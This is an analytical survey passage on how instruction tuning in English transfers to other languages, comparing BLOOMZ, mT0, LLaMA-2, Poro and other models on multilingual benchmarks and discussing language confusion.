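Muennighoff and colleagues report that BLOOMZ-P3 improves on BLOOM by over 50% on multilingual sentence completion. This must be a relative gain, from an average of about 50% to about 75%, because a gain of 50 percentage points would mean an almost perfect score.

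The developers' model card for BLOOMZ-P3 on Hugging Face lists the model's accuracy by language. All the languages in this table are in ROOTS, but only English is in P3.

| Language | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.7 | 91.0 (original COPA) | 94.7 (original StoryCloze) |
| Spanish | 59.3 | – | 94.4 |
| French | 58.0 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 57.3 | 81.0 | – |
| Chinese | 57.0 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
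| Arabic | 56.7 | – | 92.5 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | – | 88.4 |
| Urdu | 51.8 | – | – |
| Swahili | 50.0 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Indonesian | – | 87.0 | 92.6 |
| Basque | – | – | 86.7 |
| Telugu | – | – | 79.9 |
| Tamil | – | 69.0 | – |

In Spanish, BLOOMZ-P3 scores within half a point of its English result on both tests, although its instruction tuning contained no Spanish. In Arabic and Chinese, it scores within about three points. Training on English tasks seems to have been enough to make the model useful in these languages, as long as it had already learned them in pretraining.

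Chinese appears in all four tests, so its results help interpret "a gain of over 50%." The table below uses chance as the starting point because BLOOM's average is close to chance.

| Test in Chinese | Chance | BLOOMZ-P3 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.33 | 56.95 | 23.62 | 71% | 35% |
| XCOPA | 50.00 | 83.00 | 33.00 | 66% | 66% |
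| XStoryCloze | 50.00 | 92.26 | 42.26 | 85% | 85% |
| XWinograd | 50.00 | 60.71 | 10.71 | 21% | 21% |

BLOOMZ-P3 covered about two thirds of the distance from chance to a perfect score on XCOPA, but only about a third on XNLI. This measure, shown in the last column, is fairer than relative gain for comparing tasks with different numbers of answer choices. Relative gain was slightly higher on XNLI because chance is lower there.

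These scores overstate the model's typical performance, though. The card appears to list the best result from all the prompts the team tried, including translated ones, rather than the median. The median is also available for XWinograd. With the English prompts, BLOOMZ-P3's median in Chinese is 51.59, which reduces the gain from nearly 11 points to less than two.

Measuring the gain from chance also exaggerates it, because an untuned model can do much better than chance with the right prompt. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM scores a median of 49.4% on the English StoryCloze but 70.9% with its best prompt. Instruction tuning helps partly by removing the need to search for such a prompt, much as it did when LaMDA-PT was tuned to produce FLAN.

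### Was it the extra languages or the extra tasks?

The XWinograd medians also show what xP3 added to P3.

| Language | BLOOMZ-P3 | BLOOMZ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.74 | 67.87 | 8.13 |
| French | 53.01 | 65.06 | 12.05 |
| Portuguese | 53.99 | 63.50 | 9.51 |
| Chinese | 51.59 | 68.65 | 17.06 |
| Japanese (not in ROOTS or xP3) | 51.09 | 57.46 | 6.37 |
| Russian (not in ROOTS or xP3) | 52.70 | 57.78 | 5.08 |

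Coreference resolution is the clearest exception to the claim that English training is enough. On this task, BLOOMZ-P3 scores almost ten points above chance in English, but no more than four points above chance in any other language. It could hardly use what it learned from English about working out pronouns even in French, which is one of the best-represented languages in its pretraining.

BLOOMZ does much better, and training on more languages explains only part of the improvement. Its English score also rose by eight points, even though English was not a new language for the model. Muennighoff and colleagues think the English gains come from xP3's additional tasks and prompts. Scores in Japanese and Russian rose by five or six points, although the team did not intentionally include data in either language in xP3.

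The additional tasks could therefore account for perhaps five to eight points in every language. French rose by about four points more than English, Portuguese by one and Chinese by nine. These differences are only a rough guide to what training in each language contributed, because the XWinograd sets for different languages aren't translations of one another and vary a lot in size.

Comparing a multilingual model with a monolingual one is also difficult when only the multilingual model has trained on the test language, because then only the monolingual model is being tested on transfer. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) describes this problem in a study of tasks about word meaning. The study therefore held the amount of training data constant and reported separately the cases where neither model had seen the test language.

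BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-P3 are a milder case because the task was new to both, but only BLOOMZ's finetuning data included French. BLOOMZ's lead in French is good evidence that finetuning on French helps with French, but weak evidence that finetuning on a variety of languages improves transfer in general. The Japanese and Russian rows are closer to a fair test of general transfer, and BLOOMZ's lead is smallest in those two languages.

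The developers released BLOOMZ-P3 for research only and describe it on its model card as "strictly inferior" to the versions trained on xP3.

### Why did some languages gain more than others?

BLOOMZ does better in languages that make up a large share of ROOTS. On XNLI and XCOPA, the advantage is clear for languages such as English, Spanish and French, each more than 10% of the corpus. The trend is less consistent on XWinograd, where Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that some of the language sets are harder than others.

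For BLOOMZ, though, either pretraining or finetuning could have produced the advantage. The team copied the language proportions of ROOTS when they built xP3, so languages that were common in pretraining were also common in finetuning.

BLOOMZ-P3 was finetuned only in English, so differences between its scores in other languages can't come from how much finetuning data each language had. Its Swahili score is ten points below its English score on XNLI and 17 points below on XStoryCloze, while its Spanish scores are almost level with English on both. The test items are translations of each other, so harder questions can't explain the Swahili gap, although worse translations might explain part of it. The most likely cause is how well the model handled each language before finetuning.

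The Swahili results also weakly support this explanation. mT0 consistently beats BLOOMZ in Swahili, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that Swahili makes up a larger part of mT5's pretraining text than of BLOOM's. The support is weak because mT0 also beats BLOOMZ in many other comparisons.

*XL-Suite* (2025) found a similar advantage in free-form writing, which none of the BLOOMZ tests cover. The researchers finetuned several models on requests paired with non-English responses, then tested them on open-ended requests that GPT-4o had translated into various languages. All the models improved, especially in the languages they had been pretrained on. Even their English writing improved, which the researchers attribute to better structure and formatting.

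### Can a model do tasks in languages it was never meant to learn?

BLOOMZ scores above chance in languages such as Russian, German, Thai, Turkish and Greek, which neither ROOTS nor xP3 was meant to include. The table gives BLOOMZ's average accuracy with English prompts, alongside mT0's results.

| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, languages in ROOTS and xP3 | BLOOMZ, never intentionally seen | mT0, languages in pretraining and xP3 | mT0, languages in pretraining only |
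|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.3 | 52.99 | 45.65 | 48.24 | 48.52 |
| XCOPA | 50 | 72.52 | 54.27 | 81.40 | 72.67 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 81.73 | 61.59 | 81.99 | 79.31 |
| XWinograd | 50 | 60.07 | 55.98 | 70.49 | 70.81 |

(The XWinograd averages for BLOOMZ are lower than the medians above would suggest, so the team probably calculated them differently. It's safer not to compare the two tables cell by cell.)

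In languages it was not deliberately trained on, BLOOMZ scores about 12 points above chance on XNLI and XStoryCloze, six on XWinograd and four on XCOPA. On XNLI, this margin is more than 60% of its margin in languages it was deliberately trained on, but on XCOPA it is less than 20%.

mT0 can't tell us whether this ability is real, because mT5's pretraining text covered the languages in its last column. Its much higher scores there are another example of a model using a language it knew from pretraining. But they are useful for a different reason. On XNLI and XWinograd, mT0 does as well in languages that were missing from its instruction tuning as in languages that were included, and on XStoryCloze it loses less than three points. XCOPA is the exception, with a loss of almost nine.

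So mT0's performance fell fairly little when a language was left out of the instruction tuning, while BLOOMZ's fell much more in languages that were also missing from its pretraining. The comparison isn't exact, because the models differ in other ways and the paired columns cover different languages, but it fits the BLOOMZ-P3 results. Muennighoff and colleagues think that finetuning on all the languages in mT5's pretraining would probably have improved mT0 further, but they used only BLOOM's 46 to study how the models handle the rest.

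### How much of these languages had BLOOM really seen?

BLOOM's pretraining text included small amounts of these languages by accident. To measure them, the team took a random 1% of the documents in ROOTS, about 51 million, ran a language-identification program on each sentence, and looked for sentences that didn't match the document's language label.

Japanese and Russian both appeared mostly in documents labelled as English, and another 19% of the Russian was in code. Some of this text probably comes from people mixing languages or writing code comments in their own language.

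The next table shows the share of the sample in each language. The third column assumes the same share holds across the roughly 350 billion tokens of BLOOM's pretraining, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for Thai. The last three columns, from the BLOOMZ-P3 card, show what the model could do in these languages after training on English tasks only.

| Language | Share of the sample | Implied tokens | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze |
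|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00003% | 0.1 million | – | – | 52.7 |
| Thai | 0.006% | 20 million | 42.3 | 61.0 | – |
| Greek | 0.03% | 100 million | 43.1 | – | – |
| Turkish | 0.03% | 100 million | 43.8 | 56.0 | – |
| Russian | 0.03% | 100 million | 50.1 | – | 79.6 |
| Bulgarian | 0.05% | 180 million | 46.6 | – | – |
| Estonian | 0.06% | 210 million | – | 53.0 | – |
| Haitian Creole | 0.12% | 420 million | – | 58.0 | – |
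| German | 0.21% | 740 million | 50.2 | – | – |
| Italian | 0.28% | 980 million | – | 74.0 | – |

The token counts are rough. The sample measures shares of sentences, not tokens, and it puts English at 46%, although English makes up only about 30% of ROOTS. A program that identifies the language of each sentence will also make some mistakes, which matter more when a language's true share is tiny.

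Even so, BLOOM saw far more text in some of this table's languages than in others. Its pretraining included a hundred million tokens of Russian, which is a small fraction of the total but roughly a thousand books' worth, and a hundred thousand tokens of Burmese, which is about one book. BLOOMZ-P3 chooses the right ending for almost 80% of the stories in Russian and does little better than guess in Burmese. These are the only two XStoryCloze languages left out of ROOTS, so BLOOMZ's average of 61.59 on "never intentionally seen" languages probably combines a similarly high score in Russian with a low one in Burmese.

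On XNLI, accuracy broadly rises with the amount of text in each language that was accidentally included in BLOOM's pretraining data, from Thai at the bottom to German at the top. Russian does better than its share of the data would predict. Similarity to other languages may also matter. Italian has by far the highest accuracy of the XCOPA languages in the table and the largest share of the data, but it's also closely related to French, Spanish and Portuguese, which were included deliberately. With so few languages, the effects of data share and similarity can't be separated.

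Some of the lower scores may reflect only lucky guessing and the choice of prompt. The XCOPA results are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 test items per language, few enough that a model that guesses will often score 55% or more. Choosing the best of several prompts raises the scores further. On XWinograd, the model card's scores were up to nine points above the medians, and a nine-point reduction would put Thai on XNLI at about chance. The German and Russian scores on XNLI, both 50%, are too high to be explained this way. English training alone therefore seems to help in some languages that BLOOM's developers left out, though probably not in all of them.

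### Could the model be answering without understanding?

Another possibility is that XNLI can be solved without knowing the language. If entailed sentences usually look more like the premise than contradictory ones do, a model could score above chance just by comparing characters.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. For example, the premise "probably so probably so um-hum" and the hypothesis "probably yes so uh-huh", an English pair labeled as entailment, are 13 edits apart. They expected entailment pairs to be the most similar and neutral pairs the least, because a neutral hypothesis can introduce a new topic. They measured 830 pairs for each label in three languages.

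| Language | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 79.08 | 82.64 | 81.52 |
| Turkish | 76.93 | 80.59 | 80.24 |
| Greek | 90.90 | 95.10 | 93.93 |

The order is what they predicted, but the differences are tiny. Within a language, the averages differ by about four edits out of 80 or 90, and in Turkish, neutral and contradictory pairs differ by less than half an edit. The team concludes that edit distance is probably not enough to explain the results.

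This seems right, but it only rules out one shortcut. A model might also match names, numbers and borrowed words that look the same in several languages, or rely on words in the hypothesis that tend to go with certain labels. A stronger check would be to train a simple classifier on such features and see how far its accuracy rises above 33%.

The Russian result on XStoryCloze is harder to explain by name matching, which wouldn't help much in choosing the sensible ending because both endings of a story are about the same characters. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the models learn some abilities that don't depend on a particular task or language, but accidental exposure to Russian during pretraining is an equally good explanation, and both may contribute.

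### What did the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct add?

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 35 new non-English tasks. Their model, mTk-Instruct, is a 13-billion-parameter mT5 finetuned on instructions. The prompts had the same layout as those in the English track.

| System | ROUGE-L on 35 held-out non-English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 5.4 |
| Copying the answer of a worked example | 50.3 |
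| GPT-3 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct | 66.1 |
| mT5, finetuned on the test tasks themselves | 94.0 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT barely did better than copying an answer at random. mTk-Instruct was clearly better than both, but it closed only 36% of the gap between copying and the supervised score, compared with 73% for Tk-Instruct in the English track.

Like BLOOMZ, mTk-Instruct was trained on tasks in several languages, so its score can't show the effect of English training alone. mTk-Instruct beats GPT-3, a different and mostly English model, but Wang and colleagues gave no result for mT5 before finetuning, so we can't tell how much of mTk-Instruct's score came from instruction tuning.

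Familiar prompts probably helped mTk-Instruct too. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with their own prompts, it did much worse than mT0 of the same size. They attribute this to its training format, in which labels such as "Definition" and "Input" mark the parts of each prompt. T0 had the opposite problem with Wang and colleagues' long definitions. Because both models also had trouble with unfamiliar prompts, a low score on the other team's benchmark may be weak evidence of how well a model generalizes to new tasks or languages.

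Training on many languages slightly reduced performance in English. mTk-Instruct scored 57.1 on the English tasks, compared with 62.0 for the English-only Tk-Instruct, although the two also started from different base models.

### Does English training still transfer in newer models?

Newer models often have some instruction tuning before researchers finetune them again, so they start well above chance, and more English training can make them worse in other languages. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found this after finetuning a model on English tasks about harmful content, such as recognising hate speech, and testing it in other languages. The tests kept the instructions in English and replaced only the text and details such as category names.

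The model did worse at classification in these languages after the full training than it had with no training. Its scores also fell on HateCheck, a set of short statements that each test one kind of hateful or harmless language.

The model did improve at rewriting offensive text politely. But before finetuning, it often translated the text into English without being asked, which lowered its score. Part of the improvement may be that it learned to stay in the right language, which would be useful but is different from getting better at rewriting.

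The researchers also trained a version on only 1,000 examples from each dataset, and they conclude that even limited English training can help in other languages. This can be consistent with the BLOOMZ-P3 result. P3 covers many unrelated tasks, and BLOOM could barely follow instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve. A model that can already do the task in German has less to gain from thousands of English examples about one subject, and it may lose some of that ability.

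*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trains models to label the sentences of research papers in one language and tests them in another. Performance is measured by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they were different.

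Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the pair of languages. Training in Chinese and testing in Indonesian gave 0.655, but training in French and testing in English gave only 0.355. Direction also mattered, with a score of 0.642 from Japanese to Chinese and 0.451 from Chinese to Japanese. English and Japanese were among the most reliable training languages. These scores measure transfer on a single task that the model was trained on, so this is an easier test than the one used for BLOOMZ-P3, where the task was new as well.

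English isn't always the best language to train in, at least for methods other than instruction tuning. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Each model was trained in one of eleven languages and tested in all of them. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, but English was often not the most effective training language. For two of the Qwen3 models, training in Bengali improved Chinese results more than training in any other language except Chinese itself.

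Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from training in the language itself. BLOOMZ-P3 was also relatively weak in both, even though the two studies used different models and training methods. English data seems to be least able to replace data in the language itself where that data is hardest to find.

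## What happens when the prompt or the answer is not in English?

A model tuned on English prompts can often follow a prompt in another language, but it tends to be less accurate and may reply in English. The drop in accuracy depends on the task. When prompts are translated from English, BLOOMZ does much worse on natural language inference (NLI) but almost as well on sentence completion. When a model has to write its own answer, a few non-English examples in the instruction tuning are usually enough to make it reply in the right language, but not to make it more accurate.

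Most of the results so far come from prompts that put foreign-language text inside an English instruction. Someone who writes a whole request in Vietnamese also needs the model to understand the instruction and reply in Vietnamese.

### What did translating the prompts do to BLOOMZ and mT0?

Muennighoff and colleagues machine-translated their English prompts for all four tests into the language of the data, and volunteers also translated the XNLI prompts by hand. The team gave the translated prompts to BLOOMZ and mT0, which were trained only on English instructions, and to BLOOMZ-MT and mT0-MT, which were trained on the partly machine-translated dataset xP3mt. The table shows average accuracy.

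| Test | Prompt | BLOOMZ | BLOOMZ-MT | mT0 | mT0-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | English | 52.99 | 49.01 | 48.24 | 51.29 |
| XNLI | Human-translated | 40.40 | 43.88 | 44.95 | 46.87 |
| XNLI | Machine-translated | 37.56 | 41.16 | 39.31 | 41.66 |
| XCOPA | English | 72.52 | 73.24 | 81.40 | 80.36 |
| XCOPA | Machine-translated | 70.04 | 71.84 | 81.16 | 79.64 |
| XStoryCloze | English | 81.73 | 81.39 | 81.99 | 82.30 |
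| XStoryCloze | Machine-translated | 80.89 | 81.76 | 83.37 | 82.86 |
| XWinograd | English | 60.07 | 59.15 | 70.49 | 73.24 |
| XWinograd | Machine-translated | 58.48 | 60.14 | 66.89 | 72.33 |

On XNLI, BLOOMZ scores 12.6 points lower when a human translation replaces the English prompt, losing nearly two thirds of its margin over the 33.3% expected from guessing. BLOOMZ-MT, which is trained on xP3mt, scores 3.5 points higher than BLOOMZ on the translated prompts but four points lower on the English ones. It still does better with English prompts than with prompts in the language of the data, so English instructions are the better choice for NLI in Spanish or Hindi with either model.

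(In the prose of the same paper, BLOOMZ-MT raises accuracy on human-translated XNLI prompts from 41.13 to 45.55, which doesn't match the paper's own results table. The table covers all four models, so it is the safer source, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

Muennighoff's team describe the lower scores with English prompts as a trade-off of training on fewer of them. But on XNLI with English prompts, mT0-MT beat mT0 by three points. On the other three tests, BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-MT differ by less than a point with English prompts. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore mostly one result for one model.

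Translating the prompts hardly hurt performance on sentence completion. BLOOMZ lost 2.5 points on XCOPA and less than one on XStoryCloze, where mT0 gained slightly. With little loss to recover, finetuning on xP3mt helped BLOOMZ slightly on both tests and made mT0 slightly worse.

### Why did NLI suffer so much more?

One likely reason is that translating an NLI prompt also changes the answers. The evaluator then compares the probabilities of the Spanish or Hindi equivalents of "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", but BLOOMZ had learned to give English labels even when the text was in another language. In XCOPA and XStoryCloze, by contrast, the permitted answers are sentences from the test item, so they stay the same whatever the prompt language. Translating the question but keeping the English answer words would show how much of the loss comes from the labels.

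Another possibility is that sentence completion depends less on the instruction. The opening of a story already suggests what to do, as it did for T0 on HellaSwag, whereas a pair of sentences could belong to many different tasks. A model that ignored a Spanish instruction might still pick the right ending. If so, the small losses on XCOPA and XStoryCloze are weak evidence that BLOOMZ understands non-English instructions.

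Translation quality also matters, and it affected the two models differently. mT0 loses 3.3 points on XNLI with human-translated prompts and 8.9 with machine-translated ones, so most of its loss seems to come from bad translations. BLOOMZ loses 12.6 points even with human translations, and machine translation adds only another 2.8. It seems to handle instructions, or at least answer words, poorly in other languages.

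### Did training on translated prompts carry over to new languages?

BLOOMZ-MT was trained on instructions in many languages, so it might have learned to follow non-English instructions in general. This can be tested with languages that were not intentionally included in its training data, such as Thai and Russian, although Muennighoff and colleagues had only machine-translated prompts for them.

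| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, English prompt | BLOOMZ, translated prompt | BLOOMZ-MT, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.3 | 45.65 | 36.48 | 35.67 |
| XCOPA | 50 | 54.27 | 53.20 | 53.00 |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 61.59 | 60.50 | 59.91 |
| XWinograd | 50 | 55.98 | 53.11 | 52.46 |

Translating the prompts removes about three quarters of BLOOMZ's margin above chance on XNLI. BLOOMZ-MT does slightly worse than BLOOMZ on all four tests. The team's explanation is that BLOOMZ-MT never trained on prompts in these languages. If so, xP3mt helped only in the languages it covers.

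"Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning" describes the differences between English and machine-translated prompts as less significant for mT0, which was tested in languages it knew from pretraining only. This is true of sentence completion but not of XNLI, where translating the prompt lowers mT0's score from 48.52 to 41.86 and mT0-MT's from 51.33 to 39.78, a bigger drop than BLOOMZ's. On XWinograd, however, mT0-MT beats mT0 by 2.6 points on translated prompts. Without human translations to compare, we can't tell how much of these losses comes from awkward wording.

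### Do translated templates help a model that never writes?

A later experiment found no benefit from translating prompt templates. Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*, worked with encoder-only models, which read text and classify it but can't write answers. Their method turns every possible answer into a statement. A question about word meaning, for instance, becomes the claim that a word means the same in two given sentences. The model learns to judge whether such statements are true, and at test time it picks the answer whose statement is most probably true:

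$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; p_\theta(\text{true} \mid s_c(x))$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the statement that results from putting answer $c$ and the test item $x$ into the template.

One study trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual model with only 276 million parameters, on nine types of language-understanding task plus translation data, in 11 languages. One version used English templates, and another used templates that GPT-3.5 had translated into the language of each example. The two versions did about equally well on XNLI, XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd, both in the training languages and in new ones.

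This contradicts the xP3mt result less than it seems to, because the two results come from different comparisons. Elshabrawy and colleagues compared a model trained and tested on translated templates with one trained and tested on English templates. The equivalent comparison for the larger models is BLOOMZ-MT with machine-translated prompts against BLOOMZ with English ones, and their scores differ by less than a point on every test except XNLI. The gain from xP3mt appears when both models receive a translated prompt, which matters to people who can't or don't want to write in English.

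On XNLI, the difference between the methods probably matters more. mDeBERTa chooses between the same two labels, true and false, in every language and generates no text, so it never has to produce a foreign word for "maybe" and can't reply in the wrong language. The experiment therefore tests only how well the model understands a language, not how well it writes in it.

The results add to the evidence that training on English tasks carries over to other languages. A version trained on English tasks reached 98.6% of the score of a 25-language version on XCOPA, 96.0% on XStoryCloze and 95.1% on XNLI. These percentages make the transfer look stronger than it is, because random guessing would reach about 70% of the 25-language score on XNLI. The "English-only" version was also trained on translation data, and removing that data lowered its scores on all four tests.

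### When the model has to write the answer

Rank classification does not show whether a model would reply in the wrong language, because the evaluator supplies the possible answers. Without using it, Muennighoff and colleagues gave BLOOMZ and mT0 a five-star review of the first *Star Wars* film and asked, in a language other than English, for the review's sentiment. Both models could handle the request, although neither had trained on non-English prompts. However, BLOOMZ answered in English.

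It learned to do this from xP3, which pairs non-English reviews with English instructions and English labels. The team found that naming the desired language in the prompt effectively controls the output. This fix is convenient, though chatbot users don't expect to have to specify the language.

Sentiment labels are only a word or two long, so they can't show how English-only tuning affects longer answers. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, studied longer answers from models tuned on the kind of requests people send to chatbots. They worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-2, whose pretraining text was only about 2% non-English. They tuned it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions written by crowdworkers, and then gave it requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian.

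For each language, native or fluent speakers rated the answers to 30 requests on several criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. The first row of the table is for English, and the remaining rows are averages across the other three languages.

| Base model and tuning data | Correct language | Helpfulness | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, Dolly, *answering in English* | 2.00 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
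| LLaMA-2-13B, Dolly | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, Dolly plus translations | 1.96 | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, LIMA (1,000 English examples) | 1.27 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Dolly | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Tower-7B, Dolly | 1.89 | 1.24 | 1.94 | 1.31 |

The 13-billion-parameter model tuned on English Dolly usually replied in the right language and wrote it fairly well, but it was weak on facts. For example, it could explain in English the rules of sports popular in the United States, but often made them up in other languages. Some of its non-English answers were also correct but useless, such as the advice, in Russian, to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it.

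Adding machine-translated examples in the three test languages made the model answer in the right language more often, but both human raters and GPT-3.5 scored its answers lower on factual accuracy and helpfulness. With so few test requests, I wouldn't conclude that translated data does harm, but there is no sign that it makes answers more accurate. More multilingual pretraining didn't improve accuracy either. Tower-7B, which is LLaMA-2-7B with further pretraining on a balanced mix of ten languages, did better on fluency and choice of language but slightly worse on facts.

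Chirkova and Nikoulina excluded answers in the wrong language from all scores except the one for language, so replying in English doesn't explain the LIMA model's low helpfulness. Its answers in the right language were also badly written. LIMA is a small, carefully chosen training set that works well for English. A random subset of Dolly of the same size gave similar results, so the problem is probably the number of examples.

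The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, also mattered. At a rate of 0.00001, every fully finetuned model except the LIMA one did well on simple automatic checks of language, spelling and relevance. At ten times that rate, the models began to mix languages and misspell words, and at a tenth of it, some answers drifted off topic. Someone who chose the rate by looking only at English answers could easily miss these problems.

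### How many non-English examples does it take?

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, concluded that tuning on English alone is not enough. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of these with Spanish ones, another 200 with Russian ones, and so on. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6.

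Helpfulness in most other languages rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off with the second. Languages missing from the tuning gained about as much as those included. Translations of the original English conversations worked equally well, so the benefit didn't come from a greater variety of requests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave much better answers, often as good as its English ones, but it still needed one tuning language besides English.

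Unlike Chirkova and Nikoulina, Kew and colleagues automatically gave the lowest score to any answer in the wrong language. Much of the jump may therefore come from the model switching from English to the user's language, not from better content. Llama 2 had barely seen Greek, Hindi or Icelandic in pretraining. After tuning on multilingual conversations, it replied to prompts in these languages in the correct language, according to a language-identification program, but most of what it wrote was nonsense.

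On sentence simplification, Llama 2 did better when the whole prompt was in the language of the sentence than when the instruction was in English, whereas BLOOMZ had done better with English prompts. The score multiplied a measure of simplification quality by the share of outputs in the right language, so a model that simplified German sentences in English would lose points. English instructions can therefore hurt a model when it has to write an answer, even though they can help it choose one.

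Kew's team also tested models on XNLI and a multiple-choice test of common sense, and the number of tuning languages had no consistent effect on either score. This fits the explanation that the extra languages mainly help the model choose which language to write in.

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) needed even fewer examples. They used Google's PaLM 2, pretrained on hundreds of languages, and a set of 4,640 English requests and answers with translations into 11 languages. A larger PaLM 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned entirely in the test language, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

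The researchers replaced 1% of the English examples with 40 examples spread across the other languages. Each language had fewer than four examples, but answers in those languages clearly improved. In another experiment, a similar amount of data in five languages also improved answers in six languages not used in tuning. When the researchers instead divided the examples equally between languages, the average score in new languages approached 50 with three or four tuning languages and then stopped rising.

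These gains probably don't come mostly from answering in the right language, because PaLM 2 rarely answered in the wrong one. The team checked 240 answers from models tuned in one language and prompted in another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. At most about 20 of those answers came from the English-tuned model, so its own rate is uncertain. If that rate is nearly as high, the 40 examples must have improved the content of the answers.

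### A clean case: Finnish

The clearest measurement of the effect of adding a little non-English tuning data comes from *Got Compute, but No Data* (Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo, 2025), which used Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model pretrained on a trillion tokens of English, Finnish and code. The researchers tuned Poro on 4,692 English conversations, then added more and more Finnish translations, which they had produced with Poro itself.

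For their test, they translated IFEval into Finnish. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword or formatting the reply as JSON.

| Finnish data added | Finnish instructions followed | Replies in Finnish | English instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.41% | 47.45% | 36.39% |
| 10% (around 400 examples) | 32.69% | 90.00% | 39.97% |
| 20% | 28.60% | 93.52% | 37.67% |
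| 100% (4,399 examples) | 34.48% | 95.68% | 39.97% |

With no Finnish examples, Poro followed Finnish instructions almost as well as it did with them, but more than half of its replies weren't in Finnish. Around 400 examples nearly doubled the share of Finnish replies but barely changed how many instructions it followed. Many of IFEval's checks, such as whether a reply is valid JSON, don't depend on the reply's language, so Poro could pass them without replying in Finnish. IFEval doesn't measure whether replies are true, so the experiment can't show whether Finnish data made them more accurate.

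The errors that remained after training on all the Finnish data were mostly small. The language detector rejected 22 replies, and 19 of those mixed Finnish with another language.

Poro's result is evidence against the idea that a model will reply in the right language if it saw enough of that language in pretraining. Finnish made up 129 billion of Poro's trillion tokens, yet Poro replied in Finnish less than half the time. LLaMA-2 saw far less French, Portuguese and Russian but usually replied in the right language. The amount of tuning data may explain part of the difference, since Dolly is about three times as large as Poro's English set. But it can't explain all of it, because PaLM 2 did well with a set as small as Poro's.

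### Why are a few examples enough?

The rules "reply in English" and "reply in the language of the request" fit English-only tuning data equally well. A handful of examples in other languages is enough to rule out "reply in English". Kew and colleagues similarly suggest that a little multilingual data teaches the model a simple mapping from the language of the input to the language of the output.

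If this account is right, newer models with English-centred tuning should still have the problem, and some do. Several recent studies examine "language confusion", in which a model replies wholly or partly in an unintended language. One of them, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a version that had multilingual instruction tuning. The ordinary version often switched language between lines, usually to English, while the multilingual one almost never did.

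A different remedy is to penalise wrong-language answers directly. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, point out that ordinary finetuning makes the correct tokens more probable without explicitly penalising a switch to another language. They used ORPO, which adds a penalty for unwanted outputs to the usual training loss. The model then kept to the right language even when it chose words more randomly, and its general question answering didn't get worse.

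The Finnish experiment suggests that the penalty has to target language specifically. Zosa and colleagues also trained Poro on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. Training on English pairs alone slightly raised the share of Finnish instructions it followed, from 34.48% to 36.65%, but didn't raise the share of replies in Finnish. They suspect this is because both answers in each pair were in the same language, so no answer was rejected for being in the wrong language.

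## How much did the number and variety of training tasks matter?

Models trained on more tasks generally did better on held-out ones, but with diminishing returns. Extra examples of the same tasks hardly helped. Most of the experiments increased the number and variety of tasks together, so it is harder to tell which of the two produced the benefit.

The FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions papers each repeated their training with different numbers of tasks. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2022) did the same on a larger scale. It merged eight existing collections, including the data used in the other three papers, into one of 1,991 tasks and used it to finetune OPT, a family of decoder-only base models that perform about as well as GPT-3.

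| Model | What changed | How the team chose what to add | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 1 to 7 clusters | Clusters with the most datasets first | NLI, closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning |
| T0 | 39, 49 and 55 datasets | GPT-3's evaluation datasets, then SuperGLUE | Five NLI datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | Up to 757 tasks | At random | 119 English tasks |
| OPT-IML | 16 to 1,024 tasks | At random | 35 tasks, some of familiar types |
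| OPT-IML | 4 to 93 clusters | Clusters with the most tasks first | The same 35 tasks |

### Adding clusters to FLAN and datasets to T0

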